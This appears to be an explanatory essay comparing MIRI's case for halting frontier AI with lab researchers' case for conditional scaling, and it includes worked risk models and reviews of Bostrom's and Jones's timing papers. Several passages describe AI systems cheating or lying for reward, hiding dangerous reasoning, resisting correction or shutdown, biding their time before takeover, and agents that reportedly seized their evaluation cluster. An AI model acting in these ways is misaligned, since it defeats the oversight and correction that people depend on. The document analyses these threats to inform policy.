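# Halting frontier AI or scaling it under conditions: the policies that follow from MIRI's and lab researchers' threat models

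## What the two sides share and where their advice parts

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. People who take this possibility seriously disagree about what to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants governments to halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI through an international agreement. Many researchers at and around the leading AI companies would rather development continue under safety conditions, and since September 2026 several company leaders have also said it should slow down.

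### Who the parties are

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had dropped that assumption, and the institute turned to the problem researchers now call alignment, which is making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. By MIRI's account, its leaders had become pessimistic by 2020 about anyone solving the problem in time, and in a January 2024 strategy update they put policy and public communication ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, who joined in 2012, is chief executive, according to MIRI's *Our Team*, and Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, is president. Soares and Yudkowsky are the institute's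 best-known voices, partly through their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The other side has no institution of its own and no agreed programme. Dario Amodei, its most prominent figure, is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. Jan Leike had joined a year earlier from OpenAI, where he co-led a team working on aligning superintelligent systems. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. The resignation of another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, made news in September 2026, and Fortune (2026) named Hubinger as one of two current employees who publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had said.

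Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt work outside the companies. Shlegeris and Greenblatt are at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be misaligned. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is looking for a theoretical fallback in case today's alignment methods fail. He is only loosely independent, since he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee. While at OpenAI, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He also advises the US government's main AI agency, where he was head of safety until this year.

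People on the two sides know one another well. Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI before he joined Anthropic (MATS, *Evan Hubinger*), and MIRI helped set up a shared office for Redwood and similar groups.

### Vocabulary

Most writers on existential risk would count permanent rule by machines as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Christiano worries mainly about machines taking power. In three public lectures, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he defined an AI takeover as a situation where AI systems with their own goals run things on Earth as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would have as much chance as a lone citizen against the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but even if nobody did, he would regard it as the end of human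 self-determination.

Superintelligence means AI that substantially surpasses humans in all the capacities that matter. AI is now overtaking people in one field after another, but that doesn't amount to superintelligence until few fields are left. The people named here worry most about AI getting there through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its more capable successors, so each advance helps produce the next.

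Alignment is separate from protection against misuse, because a model that faithfully did what its user asked could still help that user build a biological weapon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and testing, while the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

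A threat model is an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe, including what fails, in what order, and with what warning. Soares outlined one in an October 2026 interview, which IBTimes UK reported in *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). In his account, a sufficiently capable AI develops objectives that conflict with human interests, evades oversight, and acquires the resources to operate without its makers. Christiano starts earlier, with training. He argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. He sees a conflict that could escalate until AI systems try to end human control permanently. He also thinks one clear warning has already come, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI took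 over the computing cluster running their evaluation. In his reading, the incident followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

### What they agree on

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement in which it called for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of researchers and public figures, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make current AI possible.

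The sentence doesn't mention a treaty, a pause, a safety standard or any other policy, and its two comparisons suggest different ones. States deal with nuclear weapons partly through a treaty that forbids most countries to have them, but they deal with pandemics through surveillance, vaccines and preparation. Someone could sincerely sign the sentence and go on training larger models, as the companies of all three chief executives did, or sign it and want all such training to stop.

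The agreement has since become more specific. MIRI's website describes the alignment problem as "not on track to be solved" before companies succeed in building smarter-than-human AI. Hubinger came close to the same judgement from inside Anthropic. In a September 2026 post, quoted by the Hindustan Times in *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and added that the company was not clearly on course to find one. Christiano holds that none of the current fixes can be relied on yet. MIRI concludes from this that the only reasonable response is to stop. Hubinger thinks that the risk from present models is low and that Anthropic is trying its best.

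Amodei is more hopeful than any of them. He rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and he believes the right choices can make it very small. But his long-term hopes for AI are closer to MIRI's than their reputations suggest. Amodei expects AI to bring great gains in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. MIRI wants its halt to last until someone has solved alignment, and its leaders would think it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

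### Estimates of the danger

People in this field often give a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began as slang, but by late 2023 it had spread enough that Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the participants, including Bourgon, for their p(doom).

The highest institutional figure comes from MIRI. *The problem*, an introduction to the subject that the institute put on its site in February 2025, gives its research leadership's estimate that human extinction is more than 90% likely if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. The estimate has no end date. In the October 2026 interview, Soares put the probability that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50%. In September 2026, Hubinger put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.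 Christiano spoke about AI takeover in November 2026. He thought the risk was high within three years, and said that if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could, the chance would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the true probability is much lower, since he does not expect the world to take quite that path, and he warned that any such number is a subjective opinion, not based on a quantitative model or a set of past cases.

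Comparing these numbers directly doesn't show who is most worried, partly because they cover different time spans. Similar figures over three and ten years can reflect very different levels of alarm. If the yearly risk were a constant *h*, the risk over *T* years would be 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. On that assumption, 10% over ten years comes to about 1% a year, or 3% over three years, while 50% over three years would grow to about 90% over ten.

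The formula also cannot convert one estimate into the other, because nobody in this dispute thinks the risk is constant over time. Hubinger assigns little of it to present models and worries about superintelligence. Christiano sees material risk in the next six to twelve months and much of the total after that. To turn a person's ten-year estimate into a three-year one, a reader would need to know when that person expects superintelligence to arrive, which a percentage alone does not include.

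The estimates also differ in the events they cover and the conditions attached to them. Christiano's 50% is the chance of a takeover, which need not kill everyone, rather than the chance of extinction. MIRI's "upward of 90%" is conditional on governments failing to act, while the "above 50%" from Soares, its president, has no such condition, so one person could hold both views. As a hypothetical example, if extinction has a probability of 90% without a strong policy response and 10% with one, and a response is as likely as not, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%.

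Only the estimates from Soares and Hubinger cover the same event over nearly the same ten years, and even these are lower bounds. Someone who put the probability at 60% could truthfully give either answer. Hubinger probably means something well below Soares's figure, or he would have given a higher lower bound, but how far below is unknown.

### What they ask for

The two sides' policy demands are easier to compare than their probability estimates. MIRI prefers a halt. In case governments will not yet agree to one, its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* recommends that they build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical capacity to impose a halt later.

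Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. For years Anthropic's main answer to the danger was its Responsible Scaling Policy, which *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024) described as a set of voluntary commitments on reducing catastrophic risks. Amodei went further in September 2026, calling for slower growth in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November he proposed principles for legislation, which Common Dreams summarised in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

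The table shows the positions at the start of December 2026. Christiano has his own row because his advice matches neither side's.

| | Asks of companies | Asks of governments |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Stop developing AI until alignment is solved. Soares would have researchers turn to specialised uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. | Agree internationally to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Until then, build the off switch: identify the developers, track the hardware, and confine advanced AI work to a few monitored sites. |
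| Amodei | Slow the growth of capabilities. Give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. | Require risk assessments and independent tests, with power to block unsafe models. Set safety thresholds for further advances, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successors. Coordinate with China on safety and keep export controls. |
| Christiano | Probably slow down now. Be open about risks and adopt shared safety standards. | Build the security and governance needed to brake harder later. Coordinate internationally. |

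The two sides' proposals for government powers overlap more than their slogans suggest. A state that placed evaluators inside every frontier company and could block a model would have part of an off switch. MIRI expects the off switch to appeal to people who reject a ban, because the same machinery would help with smaller AI accidents. However, Amodei's proposals do not include tracking hardware, and a law in one country would not bind developers elsewhere. MIRI maintains that an off switch can prevent extinction only if its reach is wide enough.

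The two sides differ more sharply on what should happen when nobody can show whether the next model is safe. Under MIRI's proposal, development would already have stopped, and anyone who wanted to resume it would first have to solve alignment. Under Amodei's principles, development continues at a reduced speed, and a particular model is delayed if it fails a test or misses a threshold. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. MIRI's leaders believe that nobody currently knows how to develop AI safely, and they consider that sufficient reason to stop.

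## How assumptions about risk turn into a choice of policy

People who agree about the danger can still make different choices, even inside one company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as the Hindustan Times reported in *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026). Evan Hubinger is also alarmed but has stayed at Anthropic.

Their p(doom)s could not explain the difference, because a p(doom) is a single forecast based on what a person expects companies and governments to do. Choosing a policy means comparing forecasts for the different plans people might follow. It also means judging how likely each plan is to happen, since the safest plan is not the best one to work on if it is very unlikely. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under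 Plan A, which needs the most political will, to 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. He nevertheless suggests working mainly on Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

### Seven quantities

A rough comparison between building on under conditions and attempting a halt needs seven numbers:

- *d*: the chance of an existential catastrophe if AI develops on the current schedule.
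- *k*: the factor by which each added year of preparation multiplies *d*. If *k* is 0.60, a year of preparation removes 40% of the remaining risk. If *k* is 0.98, it removes 2%.
- *s*: the slack, in years, that careful companies can win for extra preparation while development continues, for instance by spending a lead over their rivals.
- *q*: the chance that an attempted halt holds.
- *T*: the length of the halt in years.
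- *w*: the chance of catastrophe if the attempt fails.
- *b*: the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, while the world waits.

Only *d* resembles a p(doom), but someone who expects governments to slow AI development will have a p(doom) below *d*.

Some apparent disagreements about the size of the danger are actually about *k* and *s*. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, answered Dario Amodei's latest proposals in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He reads Amodei as expecting a slowdown within the United States to be nearly enough to make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. In the terms used here, he believes *k* is too close to 1 for the available *s*.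 Most of the evidence on *k* comes from the argument over whether lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones.

### The two formulas

Conditional scaling means continuing to develop AI while taking whatever extra time the careful companies can afford. The risk starts at *d*, and each of the *s* extra years multiplies it by *k*, so

risk under conditional scaling = *d*·*k*^*s*.

A halt can turn out in two ways. If it holds, humanity has to get through two dangers in turn. It must first survive *T* years of other risks, which has probability (1 − *b*)^*T*. Then development resumes, and after *T* years of preparation the danger from AI has fallen to *d*·*k*^*T*, so the chance of surviving it is 1 − *d*·*k*^*T*. Multiplying the two chances gives the probability of surviving both, and subtracting that from 1 gives the risk under a halt that holds. If the attempt fails, the risk is *w*.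 Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

risk of attempting a halt = *q*·[1 − (1 − *b*)^*T*·(1 − *d*·*k*^*T*)] + (1 − *q*)·*w*.

Setting the two risks equal and solving for *q* gives the break-even probability, which is the lowest chance of success at which attempting a halt is no more dangerous than scaling. With *H* for the risk under a halt that holds,

break-even *q* = (*w* − *d*·*k*^*s*) / (*w* − *H*).

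The numerator is the extra risk from attempting a halt and failing, compared with scaling from the start. The denominator is the difference in risk between a failed halt and a successful one. If *H* is higher than the risk under scaling, the fraction exceeds 1, and no chance of success is high enough to justify attempting a halt.

### Two worked cases

The inputs below are invented to show how the reasoning works and are not estimates. In both cases, careful companies have a year and a half of slack, the other risks are 0.2% a year, and a 40-year halt has a 10% chance of holding.

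In case A the danger is very high and each year of preparation barely reduces it (*d* = 0.95, *k* = 0.98, *w* = 0.96). Scaling carries a risk of 0.95 × 0.98^1.5, or about 0.92. If a halt holds, 40 years of preparation reduce the AI risk to 0.95 × 0.98^40, or 0.42, and the chance of avoiding other catastrophes over those years is 0.998^40, or 0.92. The total risk under a halt that holds is therefore 1 − 0.92 × 0.58, or about 0.47. Since the halt has only a 10% chance of holding (*q* = 0.1), the risk of attempting one is 0.1 × 0.47 + 0.9 × 0.96, or 0.91. That is about one percentage point lower than the risk of scaling, and the two policies break even at a *q* of about 8%.

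In case B the danger is lower and preparation works quickly, with *d* = 0.20, *k* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.25. Scaling carries a risk of 0.20 × 0.60^1.5, or about 0.09. Forty years of preparation would remove practically all the danger from AI, but other risks would add up to nearly 8% over that period, so even a halt that holds is only slightly safer than scaling. With *q* at 0.1, attempting a halt carries a risk of 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.23, and it matches scaling only when *q* reaches 91%.

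Two people can agree on how dangerous the current course is and still have reason to choose opposite policies, because they disagree about *k*. Cases A and B don't isolate this effect, since they differ in *d* as well. Suppose instead that two people both put *d* at 50%, expect a failed attempt to leave the risk at 50%, and accept the same slack, halt length and background risk as before. If the first thinks *k* is 0.98 and the second thinks it is 0.60, the break-even *q* for a halt is about 7% for the first and 63% for the second. At a *q* of 10%, the first should choose a halt and the second should not.

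Real positions do not fit these cases neatly. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out and disputes the views of the blogger Scott Alexander, who has an overall p(doom) of 25% and thinks that a really good plan without a global pause would work at least 90% of the time. That is close to the result for scaling in case B. Yet Alexander regards a global pause as the best outcome and supports working towards one. He worries that some ways of campaigning for it would leave the world worse prepared if it failed, which amounts to a claim about *w*.

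### How long a halt lasts, and what failure costs

The halt in case B does badly partly because 40 years is far longer than necessary. Cutting it to five years lowers the risk under a successful halt from about 8% to 2.5%, because five years of fast progress removes over nine-tenths of the AI danger and the shorter halt leaves much less time for other disasters. The break-even chance of holding falls from 91% to 70%. In case A, the same cut raises the break-even from 8% to 38%, because five years of progress at 2% a year achieves little. A pessimist about *k* who would support a 40-year halt should therefore reject a five-year one unless its chance of holding were much better than 10%.

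The other change sets *w* equal to *d*, so that a failed attempt returns the world to the current schedule and does no further damage. The table gives the results of both changes.

| Case | Risk under scaling | Risk if the halt holds | Risk of attempting it at *q* = 10% | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as stated | 92% | 47% | 91% | 8% |
| A, five-year halt | 92% | 86% | 95% | 38% |
| A, *w* = *d* | 92% | 47% | 90% | 6% |
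| B, as stated | 9% | 8% | 23% | 91% |
| B, five-year halt | 9% | 2.5% | 23% | 70% |
| B, *w* = *d* | 9% | 8% | 19% | 87% |
| B, five-year halt and *w* = *d* | 9% | 2.5% | 18% | 61% |

Setting *w* equal to *d* helps less than one might expect, because if the attempt fails, the careful companies still lose the 18 months of slack they would have used under scaling. That loss matters less if there is less slack to begin with. If *s* in case B is three months instead of 18, the risk under scaling rises to almost 18%. With a five-year halt and *w* equal to *d*, the break-even then falls to 14%. So someone quite hopeful about alignment could still favour attempting a halt, if it were short and a failed attempt did little harm.

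At the extreme, a failed attempt might leave the risk the same as it would have been under scaling. The break-even is then zero, and any chance of a useful halt is worth taking. A conditional pause is meant to come close to this case. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one company stops training new frontier models, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its pause does not lead others to stop. The main dispute over *w* is whether a company could do this without falling behind.

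The best length for a halt also depends on *k* and *b*. If the halt were certain to hold, the best length in case B would be about eight years, with a risk of 2%. After that, other dangers accumulate faster than preparation reduces the danger from AI. In case A the best length would be about 117 years, and the risk would still be 28%. Some proposals fall between five and forty years. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's plan for a verified deal between the United States and China, under which superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. If this delay is treated as a ten-year halt, the break-even is about 21% in case A and 69% in case B.

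MIRI's halt would last until someone had solved alignment, so nobody would resume development while the risk was still 42%, as it is in case A after 40 years.

### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Published models of this choice mostly leave out *q* and *w*. They assume one decision-maker can set the date, and are used to work out which date is best. They also include what people gain if AI goes well, which the two formulas leave out.

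The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most direct attempt. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy becomes about 1,400 years. Launching at once then raises average life expectancy whenever

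(1 − risk of everyone dying) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

The choice between now and never is only a starting point. In a second model the risk at launch falls by a constant fraction each year, just as *d* falls by *k*. Delay has a much higher price than in the two formulas, however, because existing people go on dying of ordinary causes at a rate of 1 in 40 a year. If *r* is −ln *k*, the rate at which preparation lowers the risk, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025) and *m*₁ the rate after it (about 0.0007), the best delay is

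*t* = (1/*r*) · ln[*d*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no delay at all when this comes out negative.

With the numbers from the worked cases, Bostrom's formula gives a much shorter best delay when the harm from waiting is counted than when the aim is only to avoid catastrophe. In case B the best delay is about three years instead of eight, and the launch then carries a 4.5% risk of killing everyone. In case A it is 28 years instead of 117, and the launch risk is 54%. Binder (2021) had reached a similar conclusion in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finding that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk.

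Under most of the assumptions Bostrom considers, the best delay is less than ten years. The longest delays are best when the initial risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace, since very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it useless. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, but shortens it if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Giving priority to the worst off also shortens it, since the old and the sick have less time to wait. A separate breakthrough against ageing would lengthen it, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

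The part of the paper that matters most for the dispute over a halt drops the assumption that *k* is constant. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. He supposes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and very slow progress after that. He sums up the policy that follows from these assumptions as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause usually comes late and lasts from a few months to a few years, and in many scenarios it is best to reach that point sooner than the world otherwise would.

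If that is right, a year of halt now may be worth less than a year of preparation later. Suppose that in case B preparation during a halt removes only 2% of the risk a year, while preparation alongside frontier development still removes 40%. A 40-year halt that was certain to hold would then leave a 16% risk, compared with 9% for scaling. But Bostrom's late pause works only if the developers can stop when they reach that point and can safely study the system they have built. He adds that one company has little scope to pause alone when competition is close, and he estimates that the current leader, whoever it is, is a few months ahead.

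Bostrom also models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then a rule to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Companies' if-then commitments have the same form. Bostrom notes that the tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their decisions.

Critics of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mainly attacked how people would use it. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead*, took the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Zvi Mowshowitz covered it under the heading "A Very Bad Paper" in his newsletter, *AI #156 Part 2* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, one reader said that the calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems, and expected people to cite it as support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he would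 not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered and was examining one part of a more complicated ethics. His introduction to the online version advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, and the paper states that it does not imply any particular policy. Häggström's reading has some basis in the text, however, because reaching the threshold of superintelligence early comes out best in several of its models.

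### Jones on growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a yearly chance of ending humanity. In Jones's model, society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. A year of life in the United States is now worth about six years of consumption. The stopping point is ten if the yearly risk is 1%, so society can continue for now, but it falls to five if the risk is 2%, which is already below the current value, so society should not start.

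How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for consumption 55 times higher. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. Jones says the yearly risks behind these results are made up.

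A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when society adopts the technology. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. In two of the columns, AI also halves the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
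|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives can justify considerable risk, though even infinite wealth justifies little. Jones explains that extinction and ordinary death are "in the same units", whereas additional consumption is worth less as people get richer. For a society with a γ of 2, the 9% risk of scaling in case B would be too high if AI brought only growth, but acceptable if it also halved the death rate.

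Bostrom's 97% risk threshold and Jones's 29% differ mainly because they make different assumptions about medicine. Bostrom assumes that successful AI would multiply remaining life by 35, while Jones assumes it would double it and also gives less weight to the future. When Bostrom assumes that success adds only 20 years, his threshold falls to 33%, close to Jones's.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on AI's benefits. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because future generations would live longer too.

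In both models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's own risk is the same. Taken literally, Bostrom's first calculation would also justify a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity, because 3% of people living 1,400 years raises the average from 40 years to 42. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and that this could lower the acceptable risk.

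Jones also leaves out delay and safety spending, though a later paper on safety spending is among the sources for his 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 reported that a coding error had made the extended model miss the best answers, and that for some inputs the best choice was a pause after all. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* (2024) calls another of Jones's assumptions, that society can make a collective decision about AI, "a big if". That assumption amounts to setting *q* to 1.

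### What the formulas omit

The two formulas add up the chances of catastrophe regardless of who causes it. A model that kills everyone counts the same whether Anthropic builds it or a rival does after Anthropic stops. Many people think there are moral limits on the risks anyone may impose on others, whatever rivals do. Mowshowitz does not normally reason from moral rules, but he thinks building something that might kill everyone breaks such a rule, and he rejects the defence that someone else would do it anyway. A person who accepts such a limit could refuse to scale in case B even though the attempted halt is more dangerous. In case A the two policies are only one point apart, so a moral limit could easily decide between them.

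The formulas also leave out the benefits that a halt delays. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, which comes to about 310 million over five years and 2.5 billion over forty. The loss from waiting is greatest if superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths. In that case, a five-year delay would lose as many lives as a 4% chance of killing the roughly 8 billion people now alive would on average, and a 40-year delay as many as a 31% chance.

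In case B, a five-year halt that holds lowers the risk by about seven points compared with scaling, so it would still be worthwhile. A 40-year halt would not be, because it lowers the risk by less than two points. In case A, the 40-year halt lowers the risk by 45 points, which is enough to justify it. Counting people not yet born makes waiting look better. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from an impersonal point of view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

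Bostrom warns that a temporary ban could also become permanent, and that the system for enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarian rule. Either outcome could be an existential catastrophe, but it would count as a success in the formulas.

Finally, *q* depends partly on what people do after estimating it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that ideas which seem absurd now may become mainstream as AI advances, especially if people push for them. If everyone whose break-even is 20% estimates *q* at 10% and therefore stays silent, *q* may stay at 10%, though it might have passed 20% if they had all spoken up. In case A, each ten points that campaigning adds to *q* lower the risk of attempting a halt by about five points. In case B, they lower it by less than two, and a failed campaign might raise *w*.

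## Iterative deployment and whether lessons from weaker models carry over

The value of a year of preparation (*k* in the worked cases) depends largely on whether what developers learn from today's models will hold for far more capable ones. People who favour continuing to build expect much of it to hold, while MIRI expects the crucial part to fail the first time a failure would be impossible to recover from.

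### The case for building and learning

Under iterative deployment, a company builds a model somewhat more capable than its last one, tests it and releases it. Failures appear while the model is still too weak to do irreparable harm. Researchers work out what went wrong and change the training, tests and monitoring. They also use the model to help make its successor safe, so that safety research speeds up as capabilities grow. This works only if each model resembles the last closely enough for the fixes to keep working, and no single increase in capability is large enough to make a survivable kind of failure fatal.

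OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, gives the fullest statement of iterative deployment. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks) to arrive suddenly. In that case, developers could only prepare by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, and OpenAI gives this as its reason for at first withholding its GPT-2 language model. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with the first general one as just one point in the series. On this view, developers learn most about the next model from the current one, and releasing it helps safety. OpenAI's earlier *Our approach to AI safety* gave another reason for releasing models, that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI.

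OpenAI cautions against assuming "alignment by default" and regards insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It believes greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, but says this is unproven. If the risks of a future model outweighed its benefits, OpenAI would probably test it in secure settings, and might offer it only to trusted users or release tools the model had made instead of the model itself. Because a company can learn a good deal from a model without releasing it publicly, the case for learning from each model is stronger than the case for selling each one.

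Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its own history in this document, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025). He also thought the document subtly tipped OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such a rule is safe only if dangerous models reliably produce that evidence in advance, and MIRI denies that they will.

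Anthropic began with a more conditional version. Its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* took no position on how hard alignment would be and considered a range of cases. If alignment is easy, existing methods such as training on human feedback will largely be enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. If it is hard but possible, it needs a large scientific effort, which a company with access to frontier models is well placed to make. If it is close to impossible, Anthropic's job is to gather evidence of that and raise the alarm, so that governments and others can prevent the development of dangerous systems. In this third case, Anthropic would be supporting something like MIRI's policy. Its plan therefore needs evidence that distinguishes a hard problem from a nearly impossible one before it is too late to stop, and the essay warned that signs of the worst case might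 be sudden and difficult to spot.

### Why MIRI expects the lessons to fail

MIRI published the opposing case twice in 2025, briefly in *The problem* and at greater length in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The argument starts with how companies train models. Engineers run a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing goals into the model directly. The score depends only on behaviour. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour, and nothing in the procedure reliably selects the one the developers intended.

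MIRI's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people leave descendants, but people ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, which was usually nutritious until they invented junk food. MIRI expects training to leave an AI with similar proxies for what its developers wanted. These would match the developers' intentions under familiar conditions but diverge from them as the AI became more intelligent and gained new options.

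A capable AI would also tend to keep such goals. Long projects require a system that keeps pursuing its target when something gets in the way, as the chess program Stockfish does, and companies want this persistence because it makes AI useful. To such a system, a developer who tries to change its goals or turn it off is another obstacle. A strong model could therefore resist corrections that work on a weak one.

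An AI that has no chance of taking over gains nothing by trying, so it may behave well whatever its goals are. MIRI compares testing such a system to giving someone power in a board game, while they know they are being watched, to judge whether they would abuse great power. Waiting for a better moment is an obvious strategy that people of ordinary intelligence use, and MIRI sees no reason why a superintelligence would miss it.

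MIRI concludes from this that humanity will have to solve many problems on the "first critical try". A good theory might in principle predict how an AI with real power would behave from how it behaved in training. But nobody could fully test the theory without giving an AI that power, and if the theory were wrong, everyone would die. Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares the task to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs. The book's title states its thesis without qualification, but Soares is a little more cautious in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, where he considers everyone's death the most likely outcome if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques.

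MIRI does not predict that weak models will always behave well. *The problem* cites two experiments from 2024 in which models reasoned about deceiving the people testing them, and did it badly. MIRI objects that observers conclude from the bad performance that the behaviour is harmless. It also warns that training a model not to show dangerous reasoning may only teach it to hide that reasoning.

### Weak points in both arguments

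The first step in MIRI's argument shows that training does not guarantee the intended goals, but not how far off the result will be. *The problem* grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection at finding what works. Developers also routinely inspect unfinished models and change their methods, which natural selection never did with humans. They might produce a model whose goals are slightly wrong but which still accepts correction, and that could be good enough to continue development. MIRI answers that small errors grow as intelligence increases. This is plausible for some goals, but the evolutionary analogy is a single case, so we cannot tell from it how often this happens.

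An AI could behave well while weak and badly once strong in two ways, and MIRI's board-game example covers only one of them. The AI might already have bad aims and conceal them. Researchers can look for these in the present model by reading its reasoning, examining its internal workings, or offering it fake opportunities to misbehave, and a weak model would probably be poor at hiding them. Or its aims might change later, when it becomes more capable or meets options it never had before. In that case even a thorough search of the weak model would find nothing, because the bad aims would not exist yet. Iterative deployment therefore works much better against the first danger than the second.

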